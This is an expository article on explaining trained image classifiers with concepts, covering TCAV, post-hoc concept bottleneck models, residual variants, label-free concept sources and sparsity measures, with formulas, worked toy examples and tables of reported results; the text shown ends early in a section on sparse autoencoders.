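# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models and integrated gradients for explaining trained image classifiers

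## What does it mean to explain an image classifier with concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "zebra" or "golf ball". Today it is almost always a neural network, which learns the task from labelled examples without anyone writing down the rules it learns. A concept-based explanation describes the classifier's predictions through properties that people have words for, such as stripes, a yellow belly or a bone spur. Two techniques can explain an already trained classifier this way. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts the network's internal features into scores for named concepts and predicts the class from those scores. Integrated gradients divides a model's output among its inputs or internal units, and researchers use it to estimate how much a concept contributed to a class.

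*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every possible image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The concept "striped", for example, grades each image by how striped it is. An ordinary classifier has no component labelled "striped", so someone has to find out whether its internal numbers represent the concept.

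### Backbone, activations and logits

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) splits a deep network into a feature representation and a linear decision layer. The feature representation is the backbone $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations $a = f(x)$. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a raw score, the logit:

$$z_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

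Here $w_k$ holds one weight per activation and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Each logit in a classifier's last layer is a weighted sum of activations, so one can list exactly which activations raised the "zebra" logit and by how much. The list is of little use because the activations have no names, and the last layer of a large network can have millions of weights on thousands of activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an interpretation as a map from the space of network states, whose axes are pixels or activations, to the space people reason in, whose axes are concepts.

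One can also cut the network at an earlier layer. The activations are then that layer's outputs, and the logit is a more complicated, nonlinear function of them. The choice of layer affects how well concepts can be detected. Kim and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could pick out colours at every depth, while its accuracy for objects rose in later layers.

### What a heatmap leaves out

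The most familiar explanation of a single prediction is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the predicted class. If the golf ball is highlighted and the lawn is not, the user can stop worrying that the network recognises golf balls by the grass. But the map cannot show whether the network recognised the ball by its spherical shape, its dimples or something else (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024, *Visual-TCAV*), because the shape and dimples occupy the same pixels.

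*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap for a bird called the Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape was decisive, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other bird species also almost always highlighted the head or upper body. In another example, a network sorts faces into age groups, and the heatmaps highlight the eye region for a young child, a young adult and a person over sixty alike. A closer analysis of the network's units suggested different cues for each: large irides for the child, visible white of the eye and clear eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest.

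Kim and colleagues tested how much this misleads people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption matched the class. They then used accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether a network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from these networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. One of the two heatmap methods was integrated gradients, applied to pixels. The test was small, with three classes and two networks, and it measured only how people interpreted the heatmaps, so the values behind them may still have been accurate.

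### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed looking for the concept among the activations instead. To find "striped", an analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of their experiments, and the pictures need not come from the network's training data. The analyst runs both sets through the backbone, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the striped side.

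The original code fits the boundary with a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). A simpler recipe skips the classifier and subtracts one average from the other, which Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, write as

$$v = \hat\mu_{\text{concept}} - \hat\mu_{\text{random}}$$

where each $\hat\mu$ is the mean activation vector of one pile.

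Training a linear classifier and taking the difference of means can give concept vectors that point in noticeably different directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trace this to the linear classifier's training, which rewards only separation of the examples. The classifier puts weight on an unrelated feature if that helps to cancel noise, and this tilts the vector away from the concept. To measure the tilt, they added concepts to the data, such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, and compared activations with and without the concept. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of a standard network, the difference of means lay closer to the true direction, even though the support vector machine separated the examples better.

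A concept vector can also encode more than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures of "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

### The TCAV score

A good CAV establishes that the activations contain information about stripes. Whether the classifier uses that information is a separate matter, and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the test that Kim and colleagues built for it. Take a zebra image, move its activations a tiny step in the direction $v$, and check whether the zebra logit goes up. In the limit of a very small step this is a directional derivative:

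$$S(x) = \nabla z_k(a) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. If the zebra logit rises along the "striped" vector for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.9. Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as a neutral one and near 0 as a mostly negative one.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues relearn the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The concepts that passed this test in two widely used networks included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and "female" for the class "apron", although the networks had not been explicitly trained to recognize "female".

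The score depends only on the sign of $S(x)$, not its magnitude. If a unit step towards "dimples" raises the golf-ball logit by 5 on every golf-ball image, and a unit step towards "grass" raises it by 0.01, both concepts get a score of 1. At the next-to-last layer, the logit is linear in the activations, so its gradient is $w_k$ for every image. $S(x)$ therefore has the same sign for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1.

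Ignoring magnitude also makes the score unstable. For a concept with hardly any influence, $S(x)$ is close to zero, so a slight change in the vector can flip its sign. Schnoor and colleagues point out that adding example pictures stabilizes the vector but may not stabilize the count of positive signs. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that an image with $S(x)$ near zero counts as about one half. Integrated gradients accounts for magnitude in a different way, by measuring how much a logit changes along a whole path.

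### The concept bottleneck model of 2020

TCAV probes a classifier without changing it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead built the concepts into the classifier. The first part of their model predicts a set of labelled concepts from the image, and the second part, the head, predicts the class from those concept values alone. They convert an ordinary network design by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for getting the concepts wrong. One of their tasks was to identify a bird's species, out of 200, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade knee arthritis in x-rays using 10 clinical findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

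The image affects the prediction only through the concept values, so a person can overwrite one of them and see how the prediction changes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that value to "absent", and the head computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept labels with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error in the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The effect of a correction on the model's prediction is not evidence about what causes arthritis in a knee.

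Correcting a model's concept values helps only if those values mean what their names suggest. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with too little weight on the concept labels, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of synthetic benchmarks, correcting well-chosen concepts made most models more accurate, but correcting concepts from an automated procedure made some less accurate.

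The approach has two drawbacks, one of which is lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues compare three versions: the "independent" version trains the head on true concept labels, the "sequential" version trains it on predicted ones, and the "joint" version trains the head and the concept predictor together.

| Model | Knee x-rays: error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
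| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The x-ray models lost no accuracy. The bird models lost some, and joint training recovered most of it by letting the concept values shift towards whatever helps to identify the species. But the bottleneck did better on birds when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. A bottleneck can therefore lose accuracy, but how much depends on the task and on whether the concepts suffice for it.

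The other drawback, which is harder to avoid, is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images. For 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes each, that means about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. These labels were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so every crow is labelled as having black wings, whatever its photograph shows. Labels this dense are rarely available for a new task, as Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) aimed to remove both drawbacks with PCBM, which adds the bottleneck to a backbone after training. Koh and colleagues had already found a reason for caution about this approach. When they used linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from a standard network,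 9% of the predictions were wrong, against 3% in a network trained on the concepts from the start.

Many later methods get their concepts from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, so that it maps a picture and its own text to nearby vectors in a shared space. Researchers can therefore compare the vector for the word "stripes" directly with the vector for a picture, and can score a concept or a class from a written description, without labelled examples.

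### Three senses of "faithful"

Researchers commonly require an explanation to be faithful, and with concepts the word can refer to three separate properties.

A concept score has *concept faithfulness* if it tracks the concept it is named after, so a score called "yellow belly" should track yellow bellies in the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues define this precisely for the concept projection, the map from activations to concept scores. A faithful projection minimises the expected error between its scores and the true concept values over the task's own images. The choice of images matters because a projection learned from close-ups of yellow fabric might do well on fabric and badly on birds in a forest.

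*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches the original classifier. A bottleneck model with a newly trained head is a new classifier, so its predictions may differ from the original's. Kůr and colleagues measure this gap as the root-mean-square difference between the original outputs and the outputs rebuilt from the concepts. The gap can be large even when the concept scores are good. For example, if the original network uses the sea in the background to identify gulls and the bottleneck model uses the beak, they will agree on most photographs but disagree on one of a gull in a car park.

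*Attribution faithfulness* concerns whether an explanation credits each concept with its true share of the model's output. For example, an explanation might credit "dimples" with 70% of the golf-ball logit and "spherical" with 30%. Many attribution methods satisfy completeness, which means the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at a chosen reference point, the baseline. Completeness is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares are correct, because swapping the two percentages would leave the total unchanged.

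There is also no single agreed test for the true shares. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several tests used for explanations that select or weight input features. Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and checks whether the prediction is lost. If either the dimples or the round shape would be enough for "golf ball", an explanation that names only the dimples passes on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" involves choices that the evaluator has to justify by the explanation's purpose. Concepts are also harder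 to test in practice, because deleting the dimples from a photograph while leaving the ball is much harder than deleting a word from a sentence.

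## How is a trained classifier converted into a concept bottleneck model?

PCBM, the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keeps the trained backbone unchanged and replaces the classifier's last layer with two small linear components, a concept projection and a head. The head can be trained on images that have only class labels, because the examples that define the concepts can come from a different dataset.

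### The concept bank

The concept bank is a list of concepts, each with a vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues learn the vectors as concept activation vectors (CAVs) by training a linear support vector machine for each concept on 50 images that show it and 50 that don't.

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" uses 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of annotated pictures, for photographs of everyday objects. These concepts include objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). For skin lesions, the paper uses 8 concepts from a dermatology dataset, including the blue-whitish veil, a visual sign of melanoma. For birds, it uses the same 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues, with examples taken from the training images, unlike in the other two cases.

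PCBM, at a hundred images per concept, requires far less labelling than the 2020 bottleneck model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the older kind of model on the bird photographs with the same frozen backbone and concepts, and it needed about 20 times as many annotations to match PCBM. With all the annotations, it classified 62.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 58.8% for PCBM.

If the backbone is CLIP's image network, no concept images are needed, because CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found suitable words in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between everyday terms. For each class, they looked up what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what it is made of and what properties it has. The entry for "cat", for example, includes whiskers and sharp claws. CLIP's word vectors work for concepts such as "red"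 or "thorns", but they found CLIP less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil". Later methods also use language models or sparse autoencoders to supply the concepts.

### From activations to concept scores

Write $a = f(x)$ for the activations of an image and $c_i$ for the vector of concept $i$. The concept score is

$$s_i = \frac{\langle a, c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

where $\langle a, c_i \rangle$ is the dot product and $\lVert c_i \rVert$ is the length of the concept vector. The score measures how far the activations extend in the concept's direction, in units of the concept vector's own length. It is not a probability, since it can be negative or greater than 1. It also leaves out the constant in the support vector machine's boundary, so a score of zero does not mark the line between "absent" and "present".

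Take a toy backbone with only two activations, and a photograph for which they are (3, 1). Let the vector for "stripes" be (1, 1) and the vector for "hooves" be (0, 2). Then

$$s_{\text{stripes}} = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1}{1^2 + 1^2} = 2, \qquad s_{\text{hooves}} = \frac{3 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 2}{0^2 + 2^2} = 0.5$$

The two vectors are not orthogonal (their dot product is 2, not 0), so the scores share information. Suppose the activations move by one whole "hooves" vector, from (3, 1) to (3, 3). The hooves score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, as it should, but the stripes score also rises, from 2 to 3. Koh and colleagues had noted that post-hoc analysis has this limitation in general, because even if a combination of activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations to change only that concept.

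A different formula for the scores can avoid the overlap. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and uses the weights as the scores. In the toy example, (3, 1) equals 3 times "stripes" minus 1 times "hooves", so the scores become 3 and −1, and adding a "hooves" vector to the activations changes only the hooves score. The hooves score is therefore negative under this formula but mildly positive under the previous one, even though the image and concept vectors are the same.

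### The head

The head is a linear classifier on the scores. With $u_{ki}$ for the weight of concept $i$ in class $k$, the logit is

$$z_k = \sum_i u_{ki}\, s_i + b_k$$

If the zebra class has weights of 1.5 for stripes and 0.4 for hooves, and the constant $b_k$ is zero, the zebra logit is 1.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2. Stripes contribute 3.0 of this and hooves 0.2.

A head that used all 170 concepts for every class would be hard to read, so the training objective includes a penalty on the weights, the elastic net:

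$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(z, y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N_c K}\Big(\alpha \lVert u \rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\lVert u \rVert_2^2\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the logits favour the correct class $y$. $N_c$ is the number of concepts and $K$ the number of classes. The term $\lVert u \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, while $\lVert u \rVert_2^2$ adds up their squares and mainly discourages large ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty serves to push weights to zero. Choosing the strength $\lambda$ takes judgement, and they call it "a bit tedious" in the notes to their code. A larger value leaves fewer concepts to read but can reduce accuracy.

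The resulting weights often look sensible. In the skin-lesion model, blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks counted towards "malignant", and typical pigment networks and regular streaks towards "benign", which agrees with dermatology. Flower, thorns and red counted towards "rose". The weights can also reveal patterns in the training data. The five strongest concepts for "hair drier" included shower, bathroom and toilet, and those for "clock" included chimney.

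Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn, however, that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, and that estimating such effects requires accounting for interactions between concepts. In the zebra example, the head gives hooves a weight of only 0.4, but moving the activations by one "hooves" vector raises the zebra logit by 1.9, of which 0.4 comes through the hooves score and 1.5 through the stripes score. This increase is an effect inside the model, which may differ from the effect of adding hooves to the photograph.

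Since the projection and the head are both linear, they can be combined into a single set of weights on the activations. In the example these weights are (0.75, 0.95), and 0.75 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 is again 3.2. The combined weights must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors, so the head cannot use anything in the activations that is orthogonal to all of them. This restriction weakens as the concept bank grows, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that even random vectors then give accurate predictions. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) regard the combination of the two linear steps as a structural flaw of many recent bottleneck models because it makes the concept layer mathematically redundant, but this claim is too strong for a small concept bank.

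### Adding a residual

If the concept bank lacks something the task requires, PCBM loses accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version, PCBM-h, which adds a second linear classifier $r$ that bypasses the concepts and reads the activations directly:

$$z_k = \sum_i u_{ki}\, s_i + b_k + r_k(a)$$

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" trains the head first, freezes it, and then fits the residual $r$ to improve on the head's predictions. The concept weights are therefore identical in PCBM and PCBM-h, and dropping $r$ gives the predictions from the concepts alone.

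The original experiments used six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes in which the model must recognise 20 kinds of object, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. HAM10000 and ISIC contain images of skin lesions, which the model must classify as benign or malignant.

| Dataset | Measure | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h |
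|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Mean average precision is higher when a model ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For CUB and HAM10000, the original model is a complete network trained on the task. For the other four datasets, it is a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the activations of a frozen backbone.

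Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is fair for COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, and the HAM10000 result is impressive for a model with only 8 concepts. The description is generous for CIFAR-10, where PCBM lost 11 percentage points, and for ISIC, where the AUROC fell by 0.085.

Concepts from CLIP's text network closed part of the gap. Without the residual, the score rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10, from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.741 to 0.755 on COCO-Stuff. There were also more text concepts (206, 527 and 822 for the three datasets, instead of 170), so some of the gain may come from having more concepts rather than better ones.

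PCBM-h recovered most of the lost accuracy on every dataset, but we can infer little about the concepts from this. The residual is a linear classifier on the full activations. On four of the six datasets, the original model is too, so the residual could in principle cancel the concept head's output and reproduce the original model on its own.

These figures date from 2022. In *On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the experiments and generally reproduced the claims about accuracy and text concepts. Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2022. With a larger CLIP backbone, Gong and colleagues reached 87.27% on CIFAR-100 without a residual, compared with 87.48% for a linear classifier on the same backbone.

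### Editing the model by removing concepts

A PCBM user can change a head weight, which affects every prediction for that class, whereas correcting a concept value, as Koh and colleagues did for the x-rays, changes one prediction. If a model has learned to recognise tables partly by the dogs next to them, a user can set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero, without new data or training.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs by what else is in them. They set up 10 scenarios, each a choice among five classes in which one class changed its company between training and test. In one scenario all the training pictures of tables contained a dog, and the test pictures contained a cat. They compared three ways of repairing the model:

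| Model | Unedited | Prune | Prune and rescale | Fine-tune on test-like data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning sets the weight of the known spurious concept to zero. Rescaling then enlarges the class's remaining positive weights until they add up to the old total. In the zebra example, pruning hooves would leave stripes with a weight of 1.5, and rescaling would raise it to 1.9. Without rescaling, a class that loses a large weight has lower logits than the other classes, so the model predicts it too rarely. On average, pruning alone raised PCBM's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, while pruning with rescaling raised it by 9, a little under half the gain from fine-tuning. Results varied widely by scenario. When dogs replaced the cats in the car pictures, the edit raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.84, matching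 fine-tuning, but in two other scenarios it changed nothing.

These edits require someone to know which concept is spurious. In a second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers guessed which concepts to remove in each of nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds. PCBM's accuracy on the affected class rose from 0.620 to 0.719. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 0.604, and choosing them using the test data raised it to 0.740. Accuracy over all five classes rose less, from about 0.80 to 0.82, because the other four classes hardly changed.

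Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of pruning. In their MetaShift experiment, accuracy stayed at 0.864 after pruning with rescaling. In their user study, pruning lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, slightly below the 0.741 from random pruning. Their unedited MetaShift model was already far more accurate than the original paper's 0.656, which suggests that the set-ups differed and that there was less to repair. Pruning can help in one set-up and harm in another, so its effect needs checking in each case.

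Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, also found that removing concepts can harm performance. Six users removed concepts they considered spurious from post-hoc CBMs with a CLIP backbone. Accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, such as waterbirds photographed on land, fell on average from 84.5% to 73.9% on MetaShift and from 25.8% to 13.9% on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. The results varied greatly between sessions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

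"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" gives two reasons why removing concepts can fail. The model may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that the remaining ones are not enough to classify well, which is more likely with a bank of only 10 to 30 concepts. Or the remaining concepts may still carry part of the removed signal. The zebra model has the second problem. With the hooves weight at zero, moving the activations by one "hooves" vector still raises the zebra logit by 1.5 through the stripes score.

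Retraining the head on the same biased images does not reliably fix the bias either. After users removed background concepts from the Waterbirds model, ordinary retraining introduced new ones, "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. Enouen and Galhotra got better results by using the removed concepts to change the training data. They gave more weight to images that went against the spurious pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and blended pictures of the removed concepts into images that followed it. Worst-group accuracy then reached 51.9% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on MetaShift.

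### What the residual costs

Pruning with rescaling improved PCBM-h by about 6 percentage points in the MetaShift experiment, compared with 9 for PCBM. Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain that the residual may still contain information about the spurious concept. Suppose the zebra model has a residual with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on its two activations. Pruning "hooves" does not change these weights, and moving the activations by one "hooves" vector raises the logit by a further 0.6 through the residual. In the user study, however, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.094 for PCBM-h and 0.099 for PCBM, so how much the residual interferes depends on the task and the concepts.

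The residual also weakens the claim that the concepts explain the prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined how often it changes PCBM's prediction on the two CIFAR datasets. It did so mostly when PCBM's confidence was low, and they report that the changes only fixed mistakes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.680, so the residual must have changed the prediction for at least 16 of every 100 images. For those images, the concept weights explain the wrong prediction that PCBM would have made before the residual, which has no named concepts, corrected it.

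Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish whether a person can follow a model's calculation from whether the quantities in it mean anything to a person. PCBM-h's calculation is easy to follow because it is simple addition, but the residual's quantities mean nothing to a person. Debot and Marra propose measuring the second property by the share of predictions that stay the same when the residual no longer depends on the image.

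Debot and Marra did not apply this measure to PCBM-h. In the related models they tested, training for accuracy alone led to heavy use of the bypass, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient. PCBM-h has some protection against this because its head is fixed before the residual is trained, but the residual can still repeat information that the concepts supply. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) identifies this duplication as a general risk of residuals.

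Three methods limit this drawback. Debot and Marra add a training penalty for relying on the bypass. In a linear model that judged from photographs whether a face was young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points. Tapli and colleagues omit the residual, so every prediction passes through the concepts, and train the head to imitate the logits of an unrestricted classifier. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a third method, a successor of PCBM-h, that learns extra directions for the missing information and then tries to match them with further concepts that people can name.

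## Where do the concepts come from when no one has labelled them?

PCBM needs about a hundred example images per concept, unless the backbone is CLIP, in which case the concepts can be described in words. Most trained classifiers are not CLIP models, and nobody has collected examples for the thousands of concepts a large task may need. Later methods use other trained models instead. Some use a language model to propose concepts and a vision model to provide surrogate labels. Others extract concepts from the backbone's activations and name them afterwards.

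### Concepts from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) first ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which features matter most for recognising each class, what is commonly seen around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. They then automatically filter the long, noisy list of answers, removing phrases of more than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. They also remove concepts too close to a class name, because the concept "zebra" would not explain why an image was classified as "zebra".

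CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining concept, and a linear concept projection $W_c$ learns to reproduce those scores from the backbone's activations. Only the training requires CLIP, so the backbone can be any network. For concept $i$, let $p_i$ be the list of CLIP's scores over all training images and $q_i$ the list of scores from the projection. A bar means that the list has been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The projection minimises

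$$L(W_c) = -\sum_i \frac{\bar q_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar p_i^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_i^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar p_i^{\,3} \rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the two lists agree. Cubing makes the images that show a concept most strongly count for more: a value of 3 becomes 27, while a value of 1 stays at 1. After training, Oikarinen and colleagues discard every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cutoff they chose by hand. This removes many concepts that the projection cannot read from the backbone.

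The head is sparse and linear, as in PCBM, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The table compares this Label-free CBM with the original classifier and with an equally sparse head that takes the unnamed activations as input. Two datasets appear here for the first time. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Original classifier | Sparse head on activations | Label-free CBM |
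|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB (birds) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On three of the five datasets, the concepts did better than the raw activations at the same sparsity. Much of the accuracy lost on those three seems to come from allowing only a few weights rather than from the concepts.

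Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that explanations of this kind often cite concepts that are not in the picture, and that some concepts, such as "loud music", are not visible at all. They keep the language model's proposals but take the labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes and returns boxes with confidence values. They label a concept 1 for an image if it has a box there with confidence above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They drop any concept that never gets such a box, which removes most of the invisible ones.

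With real yes-or-no labels, the projection can train as an ordinary classifier with one output per concept. If $s_{ni}$ is the score of concept $i$ on image $n$, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy between that probability and the label $o_{ni}$:

$$\min_{W_c} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_i \Big[-o_{ni}\log \sigma(s_{ni}) - (1-o_{ni})\log\big(1-\sigma(s_{ni})\big)\Big]$$

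The boxes also provide extra training data. Srivastava and colleagues crop images to a randomly chosen box and train the projection to predict only that box's concept.

Surrogate labels contain errors, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) notes that the resulting concepts can be substantially worse than those of ordinary concept bottleneck models. VLG-CBM's detector also checks each image only for the concepts proposed for that image's class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning a concept labelled this way is nearly the same as learning the class, which is a form of leakage.

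### Counting the concepts behind a decision

A head with 30 weights per class gives a longer explanation than most people will read, but showing only the largest few weights can leave out concepts that affect the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights of each class in a Label-free CBM for birds, 49% of its predictions changed, so a list of the top five concepts would have explained that model poorly.

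They propose to fix the number of concepts during training and to compare models only at the same number. Their measure is the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average count of non-zero head weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{u_{ki} \neq 0\}$$

As before, $K$ is the number of classes and $u_{ki}$ is the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

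The methods differ much more in accuracy at an NEC of 5 than they do in the usual accuracy tables. With a backbone trained on birds, VLG-CBM classified 75.8% of the test images correctly and Label-free CBM 53.5%. On ImageNet the figures were 73.2% and 60.3%. Part of VLG-CBM's lead may come from its class-specific labels.

De Santis and colleagues see a drawback in NEC when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows the whole model at most 15 concepts. But a class can look very different from one picture to the next (their example is pineapples, peeled or in a field), so it may need many concepts overall even if each picture needs only a few. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per decision. The contribution of concept $i$ to class $k$ is the absolute value of weight times score, $|u_{ki}\, s_{ni}|$. Let $m_{nk}(\tau)$ be the smallest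 number of concepts that together supply at least a share $\tau$ of all contributions to class $k$ on image $n$. Then

$$\text{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{nk}(\tau)$$

In the zebra example of the previous section, stripes contributed 3.0 to the logit and hooves 0.2. Both weights are non-zero, so the class has two effective concepts. Stripes account for 94% of the total, so one concept is enough at $\tau = 0.9$, but both are needed at $\tau = 0.95$, the value De Santis and colleagues use. At $\tau = 1$, NCC and NEC are equal as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

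### Sparse autoencoders

A list of concepts written in advance may include some that the backbone never learned or that the images never show. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts. The alternative is to look for concepts in the backbone's activations. Examining one unit at a time rarely works, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network learns more concepts than it has units, and so represents each concept as a direction across many units.

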